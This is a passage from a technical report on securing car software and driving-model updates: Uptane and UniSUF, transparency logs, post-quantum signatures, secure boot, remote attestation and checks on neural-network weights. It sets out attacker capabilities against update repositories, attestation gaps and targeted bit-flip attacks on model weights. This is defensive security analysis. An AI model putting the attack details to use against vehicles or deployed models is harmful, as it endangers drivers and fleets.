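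5. It compares the two descriptions of the file. The name, size, hash, hardware variant and release counter must agree, and the counter must not be lower than the one for the installed release.
6. The primary downloads the 100 MB file, checks its size and hash, and passes it on. The driving computer makes its own checks and installs the file, preferably while the car is parked.
7. The driving computer signs a new version report, which goes back to the director repository through the primary.

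Checking both repositories in this way is called full verification. The primary ECU must do it, and other ECUs should if they can. A small brake controller may be capable of only partial verification, which checks the time and the director repository's Targets metadata but not the image repository. Such a controller has no secure way to replace a stolen key over the air.

The version report contains the ECU's serial number; the name, size and hashes of its installed file; the time; any attack the ECU detected; and a number that changes each update cycle so that nobody can resend an old report. If someone has blocked one file of a release, the reports should show that the car has only part of the release. But malicious software with access to the ECU's key can sign a false report. More reliable evidence requires a measurement that the software cannot influence.

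### What each stolen key is worth

The next table assumes that the maker uses release counters and hardware identifiers, which Uptane recommends but does not require.

| What the attacker controls | ECU with full verification | ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| The connection to the car | Delayed or blocked updates | Delayed or blocked updates |
| The director repository and its online keys | Withheld updates, or genuine files in a harmful combination | Any software, if the attacker can also send messages inside the car |
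| The image repository's server, without the offline keys | Blocked updates | Blocked updates |
| The image repository with all its keys | Nothing malicious until the director repository selects the file | Nothing malicious until the director repository selects the file |
| Both repositories and all their keys | Any software | Any software |

An intruder in the director repository could order the invented car to install release 7, but the driving computer would reject it because release 7 has a lower counter. The computer would also reject the file for the other hardware variant. The intruder could still combine release 8 with an older planner never tested with it, if the planner's own counter allowed this.

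A thief with only the image repository's keys could sign a malicious detector, but its hash would not match the one from the director repository. Uptane's developers still consider this theft more serious than theft of the director repository's keys, perhaps because the director repository might later select the malicious file in a routine update. A thief with both sets of keys could send the malicious detector to every car, and it would pass every check.

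Suppliers may sign files for their own ECUs. An attacker who steals one supplier's key and breaks into both servers can therefore install any software on that supplier's ECUs, but not on the others.

The maker uses the Root keys to replace stolen keys. ECUs that perform full verification can receive the new keys over the air, but Uptane's developers recommend that owners take their cars to a dealer. Mechanics there can inspect the cars and replace the keys in ECUs that perform only partial verification.

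The release counter also makes it harder for the maker to withdraw a bad update. If release 8 turns out to make cars brake for shadows, they will reject release 7 until staff use the offline keys to sign it again with a higher counter. Uptane's developers therefore suggest raising the counter only when returning to an earlier release would be dangerous. The maker can then switch freely between releases with the same counter, but an intruder who has compromised the director repository can also do this.

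Uptane does not protect against malware that was already in the file when the maker signed it. Its developers recommend combining it with in-toto's build records, and the Uptane community has approved an extension called Scudo for this purpose.

### Tests and formal analyses of Uptane

Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022) attacked Uptane's reference implementation, a working example for developers, in *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*. They drew attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it, and wrote a tool that turned the trees into 15 automated tests.

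The implementation withstood eight of the attacks. It rejected malicious files when the attacker had taken over either repository, even if the attacker had valid keys. It also withstood a rollback, a mix-and-match attack and two attempts to flood the car with data.

Several of the seven successful attacks did not reveal flaws in Uptane's design. In one, the attacker controlled both repositories and their keys, which Uptane does not claim to withstand. In two others, the team downloaded software without logging in and read unencrypted traffic, but Uptane leaves access control and encryption to the maker. The remaining four overloaded the two repositories, the primary ECU and the time server. After the attack on the time server, the primary ECU waited indefinitely for an answer because nobody had programmed a time limit.

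The mix-and-match test was also easier to withstand than a real attack might be. Mahmood and colleagues put an old file on both servers without signing new metadata, so the car only had to detect a wrong hash. An intruder with the director repository's keys could sign instructions to install a harmful combination of files with correct hashes.

Mathematical analyses have found further problems in Uptane. Hagen and colleagues report that in 2024 Lorch's team combined two verification programs to rediscover all five known weaknesses and find six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. Kirk's team showed in 2023 that freeze attacks become possible if a developer leaves out the expiry checks. A carmaker that uses Uptane therefore still has to test its own version.

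The checks also fail if malicious software controls the program that performs them. In 2021, Mukherjee's team ran Uptane's in-car program inside a trusted execution environment, ARM TrustZone, on a Raspberry Pi computer and mathematically verified security properties of the code. The team assumed that an attacker might control the ordinary operating system and the network, but not the trusted execution environment or the server.

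A vehicle maker could keep the director repository's keys in Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment for Intel processors. This would prevent an intruder from copying the keys, but the intruder might still get the protected program to sign harmful instructions.

### UniSUF, a package for one car

Strandberg and colleagues proposed another design, the Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF), in 2021. Uptane relies on agreement between two repositories, whereas UniSUF makes a separate update package for each car. The package contains keys, certificates and instructions, including where to download the software. Signatures tie its contents to the car's identification number and a deadline, so nobody can use the package on another car or reuse it later. The car goes offline during installation and unlocks its ECUs with keys from the package. UniSUF always encrypts the software, while encryption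 is optional in Uptane.

Hagen and colleagues published a formal analysis of UniSUF online in November 2025. They modeled the design in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on communication protocols and treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable. Its check showed that secrets stay secret, that nobody can alter the software or instructions, that material from one update cannot be reused in another, and that the steps happen in the right order. The check took about two seconds on a laptop. They also proved by hand that no step processes the same material twice within an update and that every update process ends.

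These proofs depend on the strong assumptions that all connections but one are secure, the car starts with the right root certificate, every component knows the correct time, and no attacker has taken over a component. The proof that every update ends does not guarantee that the new software is installed, because each component stops at the deadline. An attacker who delays an update until then may leave the car with its old software.

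Hagen and colleagues emphasise that their proofs apply to the model and not automatically to a real implementation. The proofs do not show that UniSUF is safer than Uptane, because Lorch's analysis of Uptane assumed an attacker who could steal several keys, while the analysis of UniSUF excluded such compromises.

### Updates aimed at a single car

Neither design protects a driver from the maker. If a government forced the maker of the invented detector to prepare a special version for one journalist's car, the file would pass every check, and no other owner would see it.

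A public transparency log makes it harder to hide a special version of an update. The maker has to enter the hash of every release in the log, which anyone can read and which only allows additions. Cars refuse any file whose hash is not in the log, so the maker cannot install a special version without leaving public evidence of it. The software can remain secret because the log contains only its hash.

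A car can check the log without downloading all of it. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that the log includes an entry, the operator sends the car the neighbouring hash at each level. For a log with a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The car combines them with the file's hash and checks that the result matches the signed hash. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

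A dishonest operator could send a journalist's car a different log from the one everyone else receives. To prevent this, the car can require signatures from several independent organisations that have checked the same log.

The log only helps if someone investigates unexplained entries, and by then the file may have been in use for weeks. It also does not show whether the maker has sent one car a file that is already public, such as an old release or a diagnostic version. To expose this, the log would have to include the director repository's instructions without revealing which car received which software.

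### Fixes that arrive late

Uptane can help a car detect that it is missing a release, but it does not ensure that suppliers produce releases. PerfektBlue is a set of four flaws that PCA Cyber Security found in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software from the German company OpenSynergy that several carmakers use. An attacker within Bluetooth range could combine the flaws to run code on a car's infotainment system. The researchers demonstrated this on systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda.

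PCA reported the flaws to OpenSynergy in May 2024, and OpenSynergy sent patches to its customers that September. Some carmakers had still not delivered the patches to their cars when PCA made PerfektBlue public in July 2025.

Such a correction has to pass through several companies. OpenSynergy changes its code, the infotainment supplier builds the new code into its product, and the carmaker tests the result on each affected model before releasing it. Each company may have its own schedule, and the carmaker may not know that its supplier uses BlueSDK. An accurate software bill of materials would help the carmaker find out. Uptane can shorten one step by letting the supplier sign its own files, but the carmaker still has to test them.

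### Signatures that have to last as long as the car

A car built in 2026 may still be on the road in 2045, so its signature scheme must stay secure until then or be replaceable. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in the two schemes most widely used today, RSA and ECDSA. If both Uptane repositories used one of these schemes, an attacker with such a computer could forge the signatures of both without breaking into either.

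Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The sizes below come from *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026), except those for LMS and XMSS, which come from *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026). For comparison, a common form of ECDSA has 64-byte signatures.

| Scheme | Signature size | Basis of its security | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
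| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | Lattice problems | Large keys and signatures |
| Falcon-512 | 656 bytes | Lattice problems | Complicated signing calculations |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 17,088 bytes | Hash functions | Very slow signing |
| LMS and XMSS | About 2,500 to 12,000 bytes | Hash functions | Each one-time key must be used only once |

These signature sizes are negligible for the computer that runs the driving model. With the suggested numbers of keys, a routine Uptane update needs eight signatures if the Root and supplier keys have not changed. The eight signatures total 512 bytes with ECDSA and about 19 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44, compared with 100 MB for the hypothetical detector. But a small ECU on a classic CAN bus receives at most eight bytes per message, so it would need at least 303 messages to receive one ML-DSA-44 signature, compared with eight for an ECDSA signature.

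Small chips can run ML-DSA. *Zirah* (2026) describes a signing device that runs it on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, using fast code that other researchers had written for this chip. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) measured signing on several Raspberry Pi models. ML-DSA-44 used 19–24% more energy than ECDSA on the older 32-bit models and 1.3% more on the Pi 4, while SLH-DSA used far more.

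Those measurements matter most for the version reports, which ECUs have to sign. For the update itself, an ECU only verifies signatures, and verifying an SLH-DSA signature takes far less computation than making one. The measurements also come from a Raspberry Pi rather than an ECU, so a maker would have to measure the delay on its own hardware.

LMS and XMSS would suit the image repository but not the director repository. A key with a tree of height h can make 2^h signatures. At height 10, that is 1,024, enough for 85 years of monthly releases. The director repository signs new metadata whenever a car checks for updates. Even at height 20, a million cars checking once a day would use up each key in just over a day. The signer must also reliably track which one-time keys it has used, because signing two messages with the same one can let an attacker forge others. Restoring an old backup of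 the key could cause such reuse.

A maker can switch a car to a new signature scheme over the air only if the ECU has enough memory and computing power, and only while the old signatures are still secure. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, they can send their own update first. If the public key is in memory that can't be rewritten, as it may be for the checks at startup, the maker has to replace the chip.

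### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Several discoveries in 2026 suggest that carmakers may have less time than they planned. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. Anthropic stated that the discovery did not affect any system in use. HAWK differs from ML-DSA, although both rely on lattice problems.

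On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which said they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government". The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the US National Security Agency warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

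The companies are withholding their methods, so carmakers cannot judge how soon others might find the same weaknesses. The official US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are not affected. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. They are therefore probably in older schemes of the kind cars use to check updates.

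Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. A carmaker will struggle to match that pace because it has to update ECUs from many suppliers in cars that may be offline for months. For new cars, it could require two signatures on every release, one using ML-DSA and one using a hash-based scheme, so that an attacker would have to break both. The second signature would add a few kilobytes to each release, and each ECU would need a second verification program.

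## How the car's computers prove what software they hold

After the driving computer installs release 8 of the hypothetical pedestrian detector, it sends the maker a version report. Malware could forge this report, so the maker can rely on it only if code that the malware cannot alter measures the computer's software before that software starts.

### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each program checks the signature on the next one before starting it:

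1. The chip runs its first instructions from memory that nobody can rewrite. They check the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system.
2. The bootloader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the applications, including the one that runs the driving model.

Secure boot does not start a program if its signature is wrong. It also needs a version counter to stop a rollback to release 7, and it gives nobody outside the car any evidence of what started.

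Measured boot follows the same order, but each program hashes the next one, records the hash and starts it whatever the hash is. A verifier checks the record later. The programs it describes must not be able to falsify the record, because a malicious bootloader could otherwise replace its own hash with a good one. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the first code to sign the bootloader's hash or store it where the bootloader cannot change it.

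A common method keeps one running value, r, in protected hardware. To record a program with hash h, the hardware replaces r with H(r ‖ h), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. Software can add entries but cannot set r to a value of its choice, so a malicious bootloader cannot remove the entry that the first code made about it. The verifier receives the list of hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches r.

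*Ensuring the Safe and Secure Operation of Electronic Control Units* (Kohnhäuser, Püllen and Katzenbeisser, 2019) combines both methods for larger ECUs. Secure boot starts Linux and a small protected system in TrustZone. Linux then hashes every program, library and settings file just before using it and passes the hash to the protected system. A full operating system has thousands of files that change often, so nobody could list in advance which areas of memory to hash. A simple brake controller keeps its firmware in a known place, so the bootloader can hash all of it at once.

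### The challenge and the answer

To turn these measurements into evidence, the verifier starts with a challenge, which contains a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Besides the prover, the verifier and the relying party, Birkholz and colleagues define an endorser, who vouches for the prover's hardware, and a reference value provider, who supplies the known-good hashes. The carmaker may well fill several of these roles. For the hypothetical detector, the messages would be as follows:

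| Message | Sender and recipient | Contents | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Verifier to car | A new nonce | Replay of an old answer |
| Evidence | Car to verifier | The computer's identity, the measured hashes and the nonce, all signed with a protected key | Altered hashes, or an answer from another car |
| Endorsement | Hardware maker to verifier | A signed statement that this key belongs to genuine protected hardware | A program that imitates a car |
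| Reference values | Carmaker to verifier | The hashes of release 8 for this hardware variant | Acceptance of altered or outdated software |
| Attestation result | Verifier to relying party | A signed verdict | A forged pass |

The verifier also needs a policy for which versions to accept. It might accept either of two map versions, for example, but only one version of the brake software. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a 2026 draft of a common format for reference values, which would help a carmaker that collects them from many suppliers.

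The nonce shows that the car signed the evidence after receiving the challenge, but the hashes in that evidence may date from the last startup, hours earlier. A signed time for each measurement would help, although Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on one that malicious software might control.

A robotaxi depot could receive the result in two ways. The car can fetch a signed result from the verifier and show it at the gate, like a passport. The depot then needs no connection to the verifier, but the result may be old. Or the depot can forward the car's evidence to the verifier and wait for the result, which is more current but unavailable whenever the verifier is offline.

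Most ECUs cannot connect to a server directly, so one computer in the car collects the evidence from the others and sends it to the server. If each ECU signs its own evidence, a compromised collector can withhold it but not forge it. The car should also encrypt the evidence, because an attacker could use a list of software versions to find cars that still have a known flaw.

### Evidence before and after an update

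*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, divides a verified update into a request, an installation and a verification. It also makes sense for the maker to ask the car for evidence of its current software before the request. If a car that should have release 7 of the invented detector reports different software, malicious software may already control the program that installs updates, and the maker should investigate before sending release 8.

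While release 8 waits in a spare storage area, the evidence about running software should still show release 7. After the restart, the verifier sends a new challenge, and the evidence should show release 8. From then on, the verifier should treat release 7 as a failure in this car, although release 7's hash is still correct for cars that have not updated. The verifier therefore has to track each car's progress through the update. If it changed the reference value for the whole fleet on the day of the release, cars that had not yet updated, such as those parked in underground garages without a signal, would look compromised.

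### Too little time to check everything

Small ECUs often have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds. Kohnhäuser and colleagues used a development board with a 240 MHz processor to represent a simple ECU. The board took 127 milliseconds to hash 512 KB of firmware. Secure boot, which involved several signature checks on this board, added 587 milliseconds.

Dafoe and colleagues mention two ways to move the check out of the startup period. One design starts the ECU first and has the hardware security module check the software in the background, beginning with the most important blocks. Malicious code may run for a while before the check reaches it. The other design, from a patent, checks the software at shutdown so that the result is ready for the next start, but it would miss any change made while the car was off.

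A third option is to check only a random sample, but this can miss small changes, as can rebuilding a sample of a compiled file. Suppose a protected part of the computer checks 300 of the detector's 25,000 blocks. If an attacker has altered 1% of the blocks, the chance of detecting the change is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). If the attacker has altered a single block, the chance is only 1.2% (300/25,000).

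Repeating the check makes detection more likely if the sample is different each time. A single altered block has a 50% chance of being detected after 58 checks and a 95% chance after about 250. At four starts a day, 250 checks take about two months, during which the car drives with altered software. The sample must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew which blocks would be checked next could alter the others.

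Sampling may be unnecessary for the detector, because the large computer that runs it probably has enough computing power to hash the whole file. The arithmetic matters more for the many small ECUs around it.

### Sliced secure boot

Kaster noticed that an attacker who adds a function to an ECU usually has to alter many neighbouring bytes, and designed a sampling check to catch such changes. The ECU's memory can be pictured as a table with 64 columns, in which each cell holds four bytes and the program is laid out row by row. After each software update, the hardware security module calculates a MAC for every column, using a key that is unique to the ECU. At each start, the module picks one column at random, recalculates its MAC and compares it with the earlier one.

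A malicious addition of 64 consecutive cells, or 256 bytes, touches every column, so the first check always finds it. The check misses a shorter addition of w cells with probability (64 − w)/64, which is 69% for 20 cells.

An attacker who needs more room can scatter several short pieces through the memory. Kaster simulated 11 pieces of 20 cells each in an 8 MB memory. Placed at random, they escaped the first check in 1.6% of cases and the first two checks in 0.19%. Putting all 11 pieces in the same 20 columns raises the chance of escape back to 69%. To counter this, Kaster proposes shifting the cells of each row by a secret amount that differs from ECU to ECU, so the attacker doesn't know which cells share a MAC. A more thorough rearrangement of the cells cut escapes after two checks to 0.046% in the simulation, but Kaster did not measure how much it would slow the chip.

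With 64 columns, the check was 9 times faster than a full check on two Infineon chips and 23 times faster on three Renesas chips. The speedup was less than 64 times because these chips read consecutive bytes more efficiently than scattered ones. The 64 MACs take up one kilobyte. An earlier version used each MAC once, so it would have needed 1.6 megabytes for an estimated 100,000 starts over a car's life, a large part of a small ECU's memory.

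Kaster also examined an engine controller that a tuning company had modified. The tuners had changed only 0.08% of the memory, but every MAC would have exposed the change, even with 2,048 columns. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the tuners had no reason to try to evade the check because it didn't exist when they made the change.

The method is weak against very small changes. One altered cell has a 1.6% chance of detection at each start, and changing one may be enough to switch off a password check. Kaster recommends checking such critical cells at every start. That is feasible for a bootloader or the settings for diagnostic access, but in a neural network it may be impossible to predict which few weights an attacker would change.

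If a check fails before startup, the security module can simply keep the main processor from starting. But once a brake controller is operating, cutting it off could cause a crash. Kaster suggests that the security module should then authenticate the controller's routine messages with a special key that means "compromised". The other ECUs would recognise the warning, but the malicious software cannot read the keys and so could not detect it. Other computers could slow the car when the road is clear before cutting power to the controller.

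### A master ECU that can keep the car from starting

In the design by Kohnhäuser and colleagues, a master ECU inside the car checks the evidence. When the driver unlocks the car and opens a door, every safety-critical ECU starts and hashes its software. Each ECU then combines the hash, a random number stored from the previous check and its secret key into a response key. The master sends all the ECUs a new random number, and each uses its response key to calculate a MAC of that number and its own identity.

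The master knows each ECU's secret key and correct hash, so it can calculate the response key that an unaltered ECU would have and use it to check the ECU's MAC. The ECUs never send their hashes. If an ECU's software has changed, its response key is different and its MAC is wrong. The master releases the ignition, or the power supply in an electric car, only when every MAC is correct.

The team tested this with 11 small boards, six of them Raspberry Pis. Checking one device took between 715 and 844 milliseconds, most of it for secure boot. The ECUs run these checks in parallel, so each additional one adds little time. The team projected that 100 ECUs would take less than 1.4 seconds, which is less time than a driver needs to get in and start the car. The delay matters more if an ECU has to restart during a drive, because half a second is a long time to be without brakes. The Raspberry Pis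 lacked some of the hardware protection that the design requires, so the test measured speed but not resistance to attack.

A master ECU works without a phone signal and can keep an unsafe car from moving. However, everything depends on that one computer, which the design assumes to be trustworthy. The team also does not consider attacks that only block messages. An attacker who blocked messages from one safety-critical ECU could therefore prevent the car from starting. This is safer than a crash but could still strand a driver or a whole fleet.

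A remote server is harder to tamper with for someone who has access to the car. It can have the newest reference values and detect when the same unfamiliar hash appears in hundreds of cars. But it is useless without a connection, and it cannot repair an ECU whose malicious software discards the server's messages.

### DACER, or ECUs that check one another

DACER, a system by Dafoe and colleagues, can restore an ECU's stored firmware during a drive. The ECUs check themselves and then one another. The main controller, which tracks what the car is doing, determines when a restart is safe.

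Each ECU has a protected program in TrustZone that regularly checks a random sample of the firmware. If a check fails, the storage controller, a separate chip that manages the flash memory, restores the last good version. Flash memory normally writes new data to a new place and leaves the old data intact for a time, so the controller only has to restore its earlier list of where data is stored. The controller also restores the old firmware if the expected messages between it and the protected program stop, so malicious software cannot prevent recovery by blocking them.

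The mutual check lets other ECUs in the car detect the failure. The protected programs in one zone share a secret key and a counter. In each round, they use these to calculate the same three things without exchanging messages: which ECU has to answer, which ones will check the answer, and a secret value. The chosen ECU's protected program releases the secret value only if every self-check since the last restart has passed. The ECU's ordinary software then sends it over the CAN bus. If the value is wrong or missing, the checking ECUs report the failure.

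This takes little computation and storage because the ECUs compare one short value and do not store one another's hashes. An earlier design by Khodari and colleagues also let ECUs check one another, but each had to store a signature for every ECU it might check, and the ECU being checked had to process its entire firmware.

The report goes through the zone controller to the main controller, which decides when to restart the ECU. The restart signal travels over a direct wire to the ECU's reset pin, which only protected code can use, so malicious software cannot block the restart. Zone controllers and the main controller check one another in the same way. If the main controller is compromised, its protected program alerts the driver, who has to stop and restart it.

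Dafoe and colleagues tested the design on six Raspberry Pis connected by a CAN bus, with a separate board as the storage controller:

| Operation | Measured time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing 400 KiB of firmware for self-checks | 5,720 ms | Once, on the more powerful zone controller |
| Verifying a self-check of 200 KiB | 31.6 ms | At each self-check |
| Calculating the roles and the secret value | 14.5 ms | Each round, on every ECU |
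| Producing the answer | 7.7 ms | Each round, on the chosen ECU |
| Checking the answer | 7.8 ms | Each round, on the checking ECUs |
| Restoring the old firmware | 1,316 ms | After a failed self-check |

Storage read and write speeds changed by 5% or less. This overhead looks acceptable, although a Raspberry Pi is much more powerful than a typical brake controller.

A mathematical model, confirmed by simulation, predicts how long the main controller takes to detect an infection. This time was not measured on the test bench. The model assumes a self-check every 4 seconds that detects the malicious software 98.2% of the time, and a mutual check every 2 seconds in a zone of 20 ECUs. On average, the first self-check fails after 4/0.982 − 2, or about 2 seconds. The infected ECU's turn in the mutual check comes another 20 × 2 − 1, or 39 seconds, later. A car at 50 km/h travels 570 metres in the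 total of about 41 seconds. Choosing eight ECUs in each round instead of one reduces the total to about 6 seconds.

The 98.2% is the most optimistic figure in the model. If each self-check had only the 1.2% chance calculated above for a single altered block, the first failure would come after 4/0.012 − 2 seconds, or about five and a half minutes. DACER therefore quickly detects malicious software that replaces much of the firmware, but is slow to detect a small, careful change.

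Other demanding assumptions are that TrustZone and the storage controller are secure, that the clocks of all the computers agree closely enough, and that carmakers install the extra reset wires. The shared key is another weakness, because an attacker who extracts it from one ECU can calculate the secret value for every ECU in that zone, and infected ones would then pass the mutual check. An infected ECU that has not yet failed a self-check can also accuse a healthy one, but this only causes an unnecessary restart at a safe moment.

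The restored firmware may still have the flaw that let the attacker in, so a repaired ECU can be infected again until the maker sends an update. Dafoe and colleagues also do not specify how the main controller should decide when a restart should happen. They suggest that a self-driving car could first bring itself to a safe state, while an ordinary car might prompt the driver to pull over.

### Changes after the check

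A startup check shows only what the software was at startup. Suppose the invented car hashes its detector at 8 a.m. and malicious software changes the copy in working memory at 9. At 10, the verifier sends a new nonce, and the car signs it together with the 8 a.m. hash. The signature, nonce and hash are all correct, but the detector in memory has changed since the car hashed it.

Kohnhäuser and colleagues acknowledge that malicious software entering an ECU after startup can use the response key already in memory to answer the master correctly. If the malicious software has also changed the stored firmware, the next start produces a different response key and the master will detect the change. If it exists only in working memory, the restart removes it and leaves no trace. DACER has a similar limit because it considers only attackers who write to the flash memory.

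Measuring again during the drive narrows the gap but does not close it. Geden and Rasmussen point out that a measurement of the program in memory cannot show that the right program was there before. Malicious software can be removed before a check and restored afterwards. *ERASMUS*, by Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, proposes that a device should measure itself instead of waiting for a verifier's request. If it does so often and keeps the results, an intruder has less time to act between measurements. But each measurement takes computing time, and a brake controller cannot interrupt its control of the brakes to calculate a hash.

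*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) gives a hardware solution to the "time of check to time of use" problem. A small circuit watches the memory that holds the program. If the program has changed since the last check, the circuit writes the verifier's new challenge into a field that software cannot alter; otherwise, the old challenge stays there. The device includes the field in its answer, and the verifier looks up when it sent that challenge. The field still changes if an intruder alters the program and restores it before the next check. If software tries to write to the field, the device resets.

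The circuit must be built into the chip, so a carmaker can't add it to existing cars with an update. It also monitors only the memory the verifier has chosen to measure, so it can miss an attack that changes which instructions a program runs without altering its code. *Remote Attestation* describes control-flow attestation as a way to report what a program does while it runs, but recording every branch of a large driving program would add a lot of overhead.

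### Attacks on the root of trust

All these methods assume that the attacker cannot read the protected keys or change the code that measures the software. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign the correct hashes no matter what software the car holds, and the verifier would accept them.

Birkholz and colleagues list several physical attacks that the best-protected devices should withstand. An attacker can open the chip's casing, disturb its power supply or clock so that it skips an instruction, or deduce a key from its power use or radio emissions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) mainly protects against malicious software and may not withstand any of these attacks.

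The attacker needs access to the computer itself, which an owner, a thief or a dishonest mechanic has.

A carmaker that runs its verifier in a TEE on rented servers still has to trust the people with physical access to them.

If the manufacturer generates the keys elsewhere and copies them into the ECUs, anyone who can read them in the factory can later imitate those ECUs without attacking the chip. A chip that generates its own keys and never releases the private one avoids this risk, but the factory still has to record the right public key for each chip. *Remote Attestation Assurance Arguments for Trusted Execution Environments* (Usman, Cole et al., 2023) compares what attestation requires with what a standard for TEEs provides. It finds that the TEE cannot meet some of the requirements, so a verifier needs other evidence for those.

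The maker can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each ECU its own key and recording which key belongs to which car. A thief who takes apart one driving computer and extracts its key can then forge evidence for that car only, and the maker can stop accepting the key once it discovers the theft. If a whole model range shared one key, the thief could forge evidence for every car in it.

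## Proving which model is loaded and produced an output

Attesting the driving computer's firmware shows which program is running the driving model, but not necessarily which model that program has loaded. On a small chip, the maker can compile the network into the program, so one hash covers both. On a driving computer, the weights are usually in a separate, much larger file, which the program opens after it starts. If a genuine program opens the wrong file, the firmware hash still matches. After opening the file, the program copies the weights into working memory, and often from there into the memory of an accelerator, a chip for the network's calculations such as a graphics processor (GPU). Someone could swap or damage the weights at any of these stages.

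### Hashing the weights when they load

The simplest remedy is for measured code to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the car's evidence. For the invented pedestrian detector, the code would hash the 100 MB file for the car's hardware variant, and the verifier would compare that hash with the hash of the file that passed the twin tests. A mismatch would reveal a swapped, damaged or outdated file.

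The program must use exactly the bytes it hashed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) includes sample code that reads a model file, hashes it, then opens the file again to load it. An attacker who swapped the file between the two readings could get a different model past the check. A safer program reads the file once into protected memory, hashes that copy and uses it.

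Even then, a gap remains if the main processor hashes the weights and a GPU runs the network. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two chips, could alter the weights after the check and before the first calculation.

The check takes little time on a powerful computer. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights (8.6 GB) could take 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, the 100 MB detector would take about 0.3 seconds. The 240 MHz board that Kohnhäuser and colleagues used to represent a simple ECU would need about 25 seconds, but a computer that slow could not run the detector.

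### A separate token for the model

A hash alone only shows whether the model is the expected one. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) proposes a signed token for small devices that gives more information about the model. This model token contains the model's version, source and hash and, if the verifier wants it, a description of the network's layers. The device signs it with a key from the device's manufacturer or another company. The device also produces a platform token, which identifies the chip and its software, and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer.

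The model token also includes the hash of the platform token and the verifier's challenge, so an attacker cannot combine a model token from one device with a platform token from another, or reuse an old pair. Keeping the tokens separate lets the device maker decide what to record about the model without changing the chip manufacturer's protected code. No agreed standard yet defines what a model token should contain.

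The tests used a 250 MHz microcontroller and networks that detect unusual machine sounds. The shortest version took 27.8 milliseconds and produced 1,084 bytes for both tokens. Running such a network once takes about 15 to 20 milliseconds on a similar chip. Adding a description of the layers increased the model token to 4,218 or 9,468 bytes, depending on the encoding. Attestation could then take up to six times as long as running the network, which is acceptable for an occasional check but too slow for every result.

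The 27.8 milliseconds do not include hashing the model, because the device used a hash stored when the maker set it up. A token that uses this stored hash shows which model the maker installed, even if the model in memory has since changed. The device can also calculate a new hash for each request. However, the application that holds the model runs outside the protected area and passes the model in for hashing in 12 kB pieces. Malicious software that took over this application after startup might pass in the original model while running a different one.

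### How few flipped bits matter

Weights can also change without any program writing to them. A hardware fault, or an attack on the memory chip, can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Suppose one weight of the invented detector is stored as 41 steps of 0.01, or 0.41. Flipping its lowest bit changes it to 0.40, which hardly matters, but flipping its sign bit changes it to −0.87.

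A single random bit flip in a one-byte weight is usually harmless, but a quantised model also contains some numbers in higher precision, typically including the step sizes. One wrong step size distorts a whole group of weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compared random single flips in both kinds of number. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the median flip in a quantised weight did not reduce accuracy, while the median flip in a high-precision number reduced it by 75 percentage points. A flip in a high-precision number noticeably changed 54% of the network's intermediate values, compared with 1% for a flip in a quantised weight.

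Bit flips in ordinary weights become dangerous when an attacker chooses them. *BitFlipScope* (2025) summarises earlier experiments on 11 network designs, in which between 2 and 24 chosen flips were enough to ruin a model. MobileNet V2, a compact image classifier, lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips, while ResNet needed more than 20. An attacker has to search the 800 million bits in the hypothetical detector's weights to find the few that matter.

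Random bit flips can occasionally do the same damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that flipping about 3 in every 10,000 bits at random in a language model with 125 million weights sometimes made the model collapse, and that in some of these cases a single bit caused the collapse by itself.

The damage is concentrated in a small share of weights, so a maker could protect only part of a network. *SANAI* (2026) found that the most harmful flips in one image classifier affected the top 1% of its weights. Its method stores error-correcting information for the important layers inside less important weights. Protecting the layers with the most sensitive weights, about a quarter of the model, worked as well as protecting about half. But the main tests assumed that errors occurred only in the protected layers, so the correcting information stayed intact.

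### Checking the weights again on the accelerator

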